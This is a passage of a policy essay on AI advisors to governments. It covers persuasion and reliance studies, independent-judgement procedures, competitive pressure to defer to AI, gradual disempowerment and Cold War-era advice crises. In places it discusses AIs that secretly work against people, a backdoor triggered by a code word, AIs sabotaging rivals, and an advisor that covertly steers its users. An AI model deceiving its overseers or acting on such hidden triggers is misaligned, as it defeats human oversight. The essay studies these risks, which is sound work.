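The AI lost its lead only when the researchers restricted it to roughly human length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost completely unable to tell whether a partner had made things up.

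This suggests limiting how much the AI can write and giving ministers time to read it, as a simple precaution. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with these restrictions, the AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion. Unlike the participants, ministers would usually have opponents and officials arguing the other side, though those people might be using an AI too.

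The AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's influence on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation. But a cabinet might vote on a vaccine the same afternoon, when the effect is strongest, and ministers who consulted an AI every day would give it many chances to influence them again.

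### What happens with long use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but an advisory arrangement would last for years. Evidence about long-term use comes mainly from records of how people already use AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to look for exchanges that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent the text word for word, and came back for the next message. A few later said they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

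Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software. So people seem most likely to hand over their judgement on personal questions that depend on values, which an advisory arrangement is supposed to leave to humans.

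Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, as Oberman's model of reliance would predict. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among the conversations users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell why, since both the models and the people who left ratings may have changed. They saw only single conversations, so their data don't show whether any particular person became more dependent over time.

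Doctors provide more direct evidence on whether people lose skills. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after.

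If the AI caused that fall, it reduced the doctors' success at finding adenomas by a fifth within three months. But the study had no comparison group, and the patients or the season may have differed.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no real improvement on their starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

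The two results conflict less than they appear to. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial is wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI with some patients while working without it on others, and it may be harder to stay alert when help is available most of the time. According to its title, a study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that training with AI improved their later work.

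Together, the studies leave open whether AI erodes this skill. They also concern a task that a doctor may perform hundreds of times a year. A prime minister may face one serious epidemic in a career, so they would have little chance to practise handling one, and nobody could measure a decline in that skill.

### Judging separately and then comparing

Berger and colleagues propose changing the procedure rather than the people. In their hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If their answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

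The researchers tested this by recombining more than 41,000 judgements that 1,229 people had already made, so nobody used the procedure on live cases. In all 10 datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with an explanation, and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right only 51% of the time.

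The procedure takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It is also worse when the AI is wrong. The second person sides with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who receive correct advice change their minds. But the second person overrules an incorrect AI only 47% of the time, whereas people who have already committed to the right answer keep it 80% of the time. The procedure gains about 10 points when the AI is right and loses about 12 when it is wrong, so it helps on balance if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

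The advantage has an upper limit too. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

The first term covers cases where both people would be right. The second covers cases where only one would be right, so the AI's answer determines the outcome. For people who are right 70% of the time, this gives the following results.

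| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the procedure | Accuracy of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |

If the AI were right more than about 84% of the time, people would make fewer mistakes by always following it. With a superintelligence, nearly all the remaining errors would come from two people agreeing on a wrong answer and outvoting the AI. A cabinet might accept those errors to protect itself against treachery, since two people could still outvote a dishonest AI whenever both saw that it was wrong.

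Regardless of its accuracy, the procedure could also provide a direct measure of reliance on the AI. If ministers had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's, parliament could count how often they changed it afterwards. Ministers would also keep some practice in deciding. The procedure would work less well for choices that depend on attitudes to risk, where ministers and the AI can disagree without either being wrong.

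Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying a related precaution for life-and-death decisions, either making people think for a while before they see the advice or showing it only if they ask. Such measures reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment by other researchers, but the task was planning healthy meals.

### When the advisor is almost always right

The advisors in these experiments were often wrong, which is why giving way to them looked like a mistake. Participants in the drone experiment were right 72% of the time alone and gave way in 58% of disagreements. If the robot had been right 99% of the time, the same behaviour would have raised their accuracy to about 88%, and their remaining mistake would have been giving way too rarely.

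The studies give us reason to expect that people would rely heavily on a superintelligence, though they don't show that people would rely on it too much. Participants yielded more when they thought the machine was intelligent and when they were unsure of themselves, and a superintelligence would give them reason to feel both ways. The reluctance that Berger and colleagues found might also fade if, over years, refusing advice usually turned out badly, though nobody has observed people for that long with an advisor that good.

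Resistance would matter most on the rare occasions when such an advisor was wrong or dishonest. If a robot were right 99% of the time, a participant would be right and the robot wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred. None of the experiments shows whether people would notice such a case after hundreds of good recommendations. To find out, researchers would have to give officials an advisor with a long and nearly perfect record, then have it recommend something disastrous that the officials had enough evidence to reject.

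## Could the arrangement survive competition and politics?

Unlike the participants in these experiments, governments and companies have rivals that could take advantage of a pause to think. A rival that no longer checks its AI's advice can act sooner, so a cabinet that wants to examine every recommendation may not have time to do so.

### What a pause costs

Suppose two rivals have equally good AI advisors. One waits for people to approve each recommendation, while the other lets its AI act at once. The time the first loses depends on how long approval takes compared with the other necessary steps. The times in this table are invented.

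| Task | Time to carry it out | Time for human approval | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an intruder in a computer network | 1 minute | 1 hour | Takes 61 times as long |
| Making a batch of vaccine | 60 days | 1 day | Takes about 2% longer |
| Building a warship | 5 years | 20 reviews of 1 day each | Takes about 1% longer |

Waiting for human approval could be ruinous in cyber defence or high-speed trading, where whoever acts first often wins. The delay matters little in projects where manufacturing, clinical trials or construction take up most of the time.

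Delay can also do harm when there is no rival. In the earlier example, releasing the vaccine saves an expected 52,000 lives over a wave of about four months, so if the benefit is spread evenly, each day of delay leads to about 430 more deaths. But delay does not put the cabinet at a lasting disadvantage, as it would against a competitor, so ministers need only weigh those deaths against the deaths a review could prevent. A day's review is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.2% chance of stopping treacherous advice that would have added 200,000 deaths.

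Short delays add up when each decision builds on the last. Suppose two companies start at the same size and grow by 5% with every major decision. One makes 12 such decisions a year, and the other, which waits for human approval, makes 10. After ten years the faster company is 2.65 times as large. A mistake that lost the faster company slightly more than 60% of its capital would cancel that lead, so human approval can be worth the delay if it prevents mistakes of that size. But as AI improves, the people approving decisions will catch fewer mistakes, and their approval will take up a growing share of the total time.

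The slower company may also lose business partners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they complete trades faster.

A pause that applies to everyone puts nobody at a disadvantage. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another. An automatic five-second halt in a key futures market was enough for prices there to steady and begin to recover. An exchange can impose a halt on all its traders, and a government on all the companies it regulates, but nobody can impose one on two states at war.

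Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear a military version of that crash, a "flash war" in which a small AI mistake sets off reprisals before anyone can intervene. They expect the speed of battle to reduce human approval to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They would worry less about approving every minor engagement and insist on human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, which would keep people's attention for the decisions that matter most. But some of those decisions must also be among the fastest, since a president warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to respond.

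### When refusing to defer becomes uncompetitive

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that competition will push people to do much more than shorten their reviews. He writes that as AI improves, avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible for more and more decisions. He uses "deference" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions, which is close to a handoff. People could still give the AIs orders and change their instructions, and would settle long-run questions such as how the world should be governed.

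Greenblatt doubts that having people make the highest-level strategic decisions on the AIs' advice would notably lower the standard of alignment and judgement that the AIs have to meet. If he is right, requiring human approval does not make a less trustworthy AI safe to use, because people who can't check its advice will approve bad plans along with good ones.

Greenblatt's hope is what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs that people rely on would need only to be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that were better in all these respects, which would then do the same. For example, if each generation had 20% fewer flaws than the one before, about 11% of the original number would remain after ten generations, but if each had 20% more, there would be about six times the original number. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it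 is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

If the AIs get a good start, Greenblatt tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks at ">90%?", even with only about a month's lead over less careful rivals. A good start requires AIs that are not secretly working against people, a problem he mostly assumes others have solved. The AIs must also do good work on questions where nobody can check the answer, have judgement about as good as that of the best human experts, and stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work. If the chance of such a start were 50%, the overall chance of success by this route would be only about 45%. Greenblatt also says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be far better.

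The lead matters because staying in the basin takes effort that a careless rival can spend on making its AI more capable. Suppose a developer that ignored safety could reach some level of capability in 12 months, and that staying in the basin adds a quarter to the work. A developer that stays in the basin would then need 15 months, so it must start three months ahead to avoid falling behind. Greenblatt thinks the extra work could be negligible or many times larger than the work on capability. The AIs might also gain time by negotiating with rivals or sabotaging them.

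He would begin with AIs no more capable than top human experts, because he thinks more capable ones are more likely to deceive people. He expects even expert-level AIs to work more than 30 times as fast as a person. Human approval would then be the slowest step in AI research, which consists largely of thinking and running software. His argument is much stronger for AI research than for vaccines or warships. A country could in principle let AIs run its AI research and still examine their advice on public health, although whoever won the research race might soon have an advantage in everything else.

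### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever deceived anyone. Companies now depend on workers and customers, governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse an order.

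AI could remove the dependence of companies, states and culture on people. A company that replaced its staff with AI would no longer have to fear a strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, like some oil states that don't need broad taxation. If AI also produced most news and entertainment and provided much of people's companionship, it would influence what they wanted from their government. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since rich automated companies could lobby the state, and the state could use AI to discourage protest.

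On this account, making each AI do what its developer intends is not enough, because every company and ministry could have an obedient AI and still face pressure to replace people. A cabinet could keep the formal right to decide while the state depended less and less on voters.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses "gradual" to mean slower than a sudden takeover, and notes that the process might still take only a few years.

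Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He expects that once machines make important decisions, institutions will start to resist decisions made by humans. For instance, an insurer might charge a hospital more if its doctors could overrule the AI. Shulman expected voters to punish ministers who ignored good advice, but banks, courts and insurers could apply the same pressure long before an election.

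Critics dispute several steps in this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts such scenarios at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss, since aligned AI might handle problems better than selfish and incompetent humans and so increase people's effective control. Forethought goes further and makes a case for handing decisions over outright.

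Another objection is that people could deal with the problems as they appeared. Voters with honest AI advisors could ask whether they were losing influence and elect a government that promised to stop it. That would be an advantage over the past, when people often understood such changes too late. But clear warnings don't guarantee action, as the response to decades of reports on climate change has shown. Voters would also be relying on the influence they were losing, so they would have to act while governments still needed their taxes and labour.

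As one such remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease out. They argue that sharing out the profits of AI would not be enough, because a later government could stop the payments. With the keys, citizens could withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour. This would work only if the keys controlled a large enough share to matter, and if the government could not cancel them or build new data centres without them.

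*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. This assumption is questionable if the same process also weakens political and economic systems until they collapse, because AI depends on chip factories and power stations that a collapse could shut down. The objection is weaker if the economy flourishes but stops depending on people.

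### Who controls the advisor?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks over the next five years. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that an AI race would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate no longer exceeded 10% for a race, but it stayed above 10% for the centralisation of power. These estimates are opinions, and the question about racing concerned the hurried release of unsafe systems rather than governments that skip human approval. Still, they suggest that rules may do more to slow a race than to prevent a few people from gaining control.

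Governments have already begun taking advice from AI, often from systems that private companies own. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, including on whether to do the opposite of what others had done. After criticism, his office said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information. It is not publicly known how much their answers influenced any decision.

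The United Arab Emirates came closer to a standing advisory arrangement. In June 2025 its government announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, to analyse decisions and offer technical advice. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption. The decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so in law he handed over less authority than the title suggested.

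An American case shows how such advice can go wrong. In 2025 a software engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used AI to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts and badly misread some, valuing contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The department said its staff reviewed the choices, but ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had already cancelled.

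Errors like these should become rarer as AI improves, but that will not remove the owner's influence. An AI that is perfectly aligned with its developer can still mislead the other people it advises. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a proposal that suits OpenAI. The government would have reason to doubt the advice even if it was sound.

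Greenblatt describes a related conflict inside AI companies. A wise and honest AI might conclude that its developer had been reckless, and tell people so. The company would then have a reason to train it to avoid the subject, or to settle for an AI with worse judgement. The company's leaders might also reject advice to slow down. Greenblatt gives the example of a leader who prefers a 90% chance of building superintelligence personally, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance with no such risk.

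Political factions would have their own reasons to distort the advice. Shulman notes that few people would knowingly buy a service that lied to them, but many prefer news that confirms their views. He expects products that give users an excuse for the bias, for instance by treating a party's or religion's doctrine as beyond question while reasoning normally about whether a computer program will run. Such an AI could gradually steer its user away from thinking about how it was set up. Cheap AI labour would also let a faction produce a sophisticated defence of a view that hardly any human expert would support.

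If two parties brought different advisors into government, the country's official forecasts might change with each election. That would at least be a warning sign, since honest advisors should make similar forecasts.

Authoritarian governments could do more lasting damage. Shulman imagines a ruling party that measures its members' loyalty and has an AI find ways to raise the score. The AI might find that true believers score highest and start turning members into them. Officials shaped this way would then choose the next leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, and a party that used AI to select and shape its future leaders might never again promote someone like him. Shulman adds that such leaders could come to believe their own propaganda without intending to.

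He has few remedies for a regime that wants this. Companies can refuse to supply their models, but the regime could use powerful models that anyone can download. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve what societies know, because many people value accuracy and will be able to see which systems provide it. That seems most likely where a mistake soon hurts the person who made it. A general who believes false reports may lose a battle within days, but a political party can hold a convenient economic theory for years.

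### Rival advisors, audits and legal duties

Letting opponents inspect the advisor together could help prevent its owner from steering it. In the United States, both main parties often have seats on the bodies that supervise elections, because neither would trust a supervisor chosen by the other. Shulman wants similar joint audits for AI systems that hold great power, and wants broad majorities to approve the systems' goals. Voters could then listen to an auditor from their own side.

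The technical part of an audit is harder. Shulman points out that Russia and China cannot find every hidden weakness in a program such as Windows, and an AI could behave normally until it received a secret code word. A government's AI advisor, or its army, might then start working for a contractor. Audits would be hardest when one country was well ahead in AI. Other countries would lack the skill to inspect its system, and the leading country would be reluctant to hand over a copy because its bargaining power would come from the AI.

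A rival country or party could instead build its own advisor and compare the answers. Shulman compares this to geology, where scientists from many religions with different creation stories have reached the same conclusions about dinosaurs and plate tectonics. If computer scientists on the left and the right separately trained AIs to predict events, and the AIs gave the same answer, even people who couldn't follow the reasoning would have some reason to believe that answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect agreement between forecasting systems from different organisations to increase trust.

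How much protection a government gets from consulting several advisors depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose a cabinet consults five, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that all five are compromised is one in ten billion. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that someone has tampered with data used to train all five, the chance that all are compromised rises to about 0.5%, and adding a sixth advisor trained on the same data will hardly reduce it. Two advisors built by developers hostile to each other might therefore protect the cabinet better than ten from the same industry.

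Comparison is probably the best of these remedies for factual questions, because it can expose a biased owner even if no one understands how the AI works internally. It helps less with recommendations, which also depend on the user's attitude to risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that the law treat an AI as an assistant with fiduciary duties, like a lawyer or trustee. The AI would have to be loyal to its principal, avoid conflicts of interest and keep the principal reasonably informed, without leaving out anything important. It would also have a duty not to lie to anyone and to take reasonable care not to harm the public.

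Such duties would give courts a standard for judging an advisor that favoured its developer. A fiduciary's duty to inform would also help, because an AI that says only true things can still mislead by leaving things out. Enforcement would be difficult, though. Since an AI has no money or career to lose, the penalty would have to fall on its developer or operator. Someone would also have to prove that the AI had left out something important, which might require another AI of similar ability.

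The law would also have to specify whom the advisor served. An advisor loyal to a prime minister might help to postpone an election, while one loyal to the constitution would refuse. Shulman raises the same problem for automated armies, which he thinks should reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them.

Fiduciary duties would do little to protect human control from competition. Hendrycks and colleagues propose them, along with better forecasts, in response to the erosion of that control. But they also say that control erodes through small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. A loyal advisor would often recommend those decisions. If a company's rival had stopped waiting for human approval, the company's AI might have to advise it to do the same.

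### What states have promised

Only agreements between rivals could make all of them wait. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of treaties to halt dangerous AI development, because without a way to verify compliance each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rely instead on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A treaty requiring human approval of AI advice would be even harder to verify, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether a general read a recommendation before accepting it.

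The United States and China have nevertheless affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did so at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Their statement was not a treaty and included no inspections, and in late 2026 it still had only political force.

The promise also covers only who decides, so it does little to restrict AI advice. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had reported an incoming attack would still have kept it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. But a human who passes on an AI's warning without being able to check it adds little protection. Both countries have a strong interest in keeping the promise, since neither would want a software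 error to start a nuclear war. That makes it more credible than a promise to slow down in a field where the faster side wins.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

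The EU has postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including some in policing, employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an AI that advised a cabinet on general policy would not clearly fall under any of the listed uses. A clerk who uses AI to decide on a family's benefits will therefore have stronger legal support for overruling it than a minister who uses it to decide whether to close the country's schools.

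## What happened when leaders followed or refused expert advice in a crisis?

The right to overrule an advisor is of little use to a leader who can't tell when to use it. In several well-documented crises, leaders who knew less than their experts had to decide quickly whether to overrule them. President John F. Kennedy rejected his generals' advice to bomb Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962, and President Gerald Ford accepted his scientists' advice to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976. The officials who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 did not know that engineers had advised against it. In 2020, British ministers said they were following the science on COVID-19.

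| | Cuba, 1962 | Swine flu, 1976 | Challenger, 1986 | Britain, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Bomb without warning | Vaccinate everyone | Engineers: wait for warmer weather. Their managers: launch | Gradual measures, then much stricter ones |
| Stated uncertainty | Some missiles might survive | A "strong possibility" of an epidemic, without odds | A danger that nobody could quantify | Forecasts that understated the speed of spread |
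| Who disagreed | Some civilian advisers | A few scientists, mostly in private | The engineers | Some scientists and Downing Street aides |
| Could the decider question the advice? | Yes | Yes, but only with experts others had picked | No | Yes |
| Decision | Blockade | Vaccination | Launch | Lockdown on 23 March |
| What followed | The missiles left | No epidemic, and a dangerous side effect | Seven deaths | Thousands of deaths that an earlier lockdown might have prevented |

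### Cuba: a strike, a bigger strike or an invasion

On 19 October 1962, three days after Kennedy learned about the missiles, he met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services. He secretly recorded the meeting, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the transcript. The Chiefs had agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy the plan had at least two serious weaknesses: they could never be sure of destroying all the missiles, and a strike would damage America's alliances.

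Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, sounded more certain. He said a blockade would lead "right into war" and was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. He also predicted that the Soviet Union would not retaliate for a strike if the United States made clear that it would fight for West Berlin. Kennedy thought no Soviet government could let the Americans destroy its missiles and kill many Russians without responding. He thought it would probably seize West Berlin, which he could then defend only with nuclear weapons. LeMay knew far more than Kennedy about bombing, but they disagreed about how politicians in Moscow would behave, and Kennedy had met the Soviet foreign minister the evening before.

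LeMay was also wrong on a technical point. He warned that a blockade would give Soviet crews time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles were far too large for dense woods, though American officials took a few more days to realise it.

Kennedy then split the recommendation into three options: a strike on the missiles alone, a wider strike that also destroyed Cuba's aircraft, and an invasion. He expected a different Soviet response to each. LeMay replied that hitting only the missiles made no sense, because the surviving aircraft could strike back. After Kennedy left the room, his recorder taped David Shoup, the head of the Marines, complaining bitterly about presidents who did things "piecemeal".

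The generals had a sound military reason for treating the strikes as a package, and Kennedy came to accept it. Two days later, General Walter Sweeney told him that destroying the missiles would take 150 additional planes and the whole job would take 500. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Kennedy answered that if there was a strike, it would be the whole job. By separating the options, he had learned that a limited strike was not really available, which made the blockade more attractive.

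The Chiefs were also less united than their recommendation suggested. They disagreed about invading Cuba, which Taylor had resisted. Shoup pointed out that the Soviet Union could already hit American cities with missiles based on its own territory, and that nobody had proposed attacking it for that reason. Kennedy agreed that the missiles in Cuba added to an existing danger.

Kennedy's civilian advisers were openly divided, and on 19 October they split into groups to work out the blockade and the air strike in detail. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, favoured the blockade, but *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) records his warning that it would cause serious political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker. Kennedy added that more missiles would become ready to fire in the meantime.

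Historians disagree about how open Kennedy's mind was when he met the Chiefs. History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* describes him as revealing a decision rather than asking for advice. Naftali and Zelikow think he left the meeting less sure about the blockade. They cite a later note by his adviser McGeorge Bundy, which says Kennedy asked him to keep the air strike option open.

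Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In 1992 a retired Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, revealed that Soviet forces on the island had also been armed with tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use. Neither Kennedy nor the Chiefs had known that American troops landing in Cuba might face a nuclear attack.

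### Swine flu: odds that nobody stated

In February 1976 laboratory tests showed that a recruit who had died at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, had swine flu. Scientists believed a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but searches elsewhere in the country and abroad found no other outbreak among people.

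*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what the government did next. On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not say so at the meeting because they regarded these numbers as personal judgements, not science.

One member, Russell Alexander, wanted the government to be cautious about injecting 200 million people. He asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. The centre's director, David Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. He and his staff had already decided that air travel would spread the virus across the country within the two weeks that people vaccinated at the last minute would need to become immune.

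Sencer then wrote a memorandum for the president. He treated manufacturing the vaccine and injecting it as one "go or no go" decision, and set a deadline of about two weeks because the manufacturers had to order eggs to grow the vaccine in. Only the egg order was that urgent. He offered four options but framed three of them so that readers would reject them.

An invented example shows how much the unstated odds mattered. Suppose a deadly epidemic would kill 20,000 people without a vaccine, 8,000 if vaccination began after the first outbreaks, and 4,000 if everyone had been vaccinated beforehand, and that the vaccine would kill 50. If p is the chance of a deadly epidemic, expected deaths are 50 + 4,000p if everyone is vaccinated at once and 8,050p if the vaccine is stored until an outbreak.

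| Chance of a deadly epidemic | Expected deaths if everyone is vaccinated at once | Expected deaths if the vaccine is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 850 | 1,610 |
| 2% | 130 | 161 |
| 0.04% | about 52 | about 3 |

On these figures, Sencer's plan is better if the chance of a severe pandemic is above about 1.2%. The experts' private estimates were all higher than that, but they were for the chance that the virus would spread, and few of the experts expected it to be very severe. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some may have had a separate figure in mind for severity. If the chances of spread and severity were each 2%, the combined chance would be 0.04%, and storing the vaccine would be much better. The example also depends on the 50 deaths from the vaccine, and Ford's advisers told him nothing about serious side effects. If the vaccine were perfectly safe, vaccinating at once would always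 save more lives.

The warning grew more alarming as officials passed it up to President Ford. The committee had agreed that a pandemic was possible. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" and mentioned the 1918 pandemic. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic" and that projections showed a million American deaths. Mathews later said he considered action inevitable once he heard that the probability was unknown, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that a 2% or 5% risk had not been worth the money.

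Budget officials suspected that the health agencies had exaggerated, but they knew too little about influenza to say where, so they questioned the cost estimates instead. A White House aide, James Cavanaugh, considered making the vaccine first and deciding later how to distribute it. Someone at the health department told him that air travel ruled this out, and he dropped the idea.

Ford tried to test the advice. He asked to hear from leading scientists, and on 24 March Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, perhaps the most famous vaccine researchers in the country, came to the White House with other experts. Alexander was not on the guest list. Salk and Sabin were bitter rivals, so Cavanaugh expected Salk to expose any weakness in a plan that Sabin supported, but both endorsed it. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, there was a long silence. He then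 offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to raise doubts in private.

Most of the guests Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had assumed that Ford had already decided and that the meeting was for show. One regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was certain. Ford took the guests' silence for agreement and announced the programme that afternoon. CBS reported that evening that some doctors and health officials thought it premature but were afraid to say so publicly.

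Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people.

Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, appointed Joseph Califano as health secretary, and within two weeks Califano had to decide whether to release some of the remaining vaccine. Another strain of flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. Califano took the experts' advice and released the combined vaccine. He recalled knowing so little that he struggled even to work out which questions to ask.

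### Challenger: a warning that stopped halfway

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. They feared that cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. That evening they advised NASA, the American space agency, not to launch unless the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C).

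The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes the participants' testimony at length. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, showed that soot had blown past a seal on the coldest earlier flight. Someone objected that this had also happened on a flight at 75°F. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He knew only that conditions were moving in a bad direction, away from those in which the seals had worked.

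George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against the company's wishes. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that after 24 successful flights the company was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against launching. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and the company told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it recommended launching.

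Lund later explained why he had given way. The company normally had to convince NASA that a rocket was ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it had no such proof. The same evidence therefore supported opposite decisions, depending on which side had to prove its case.

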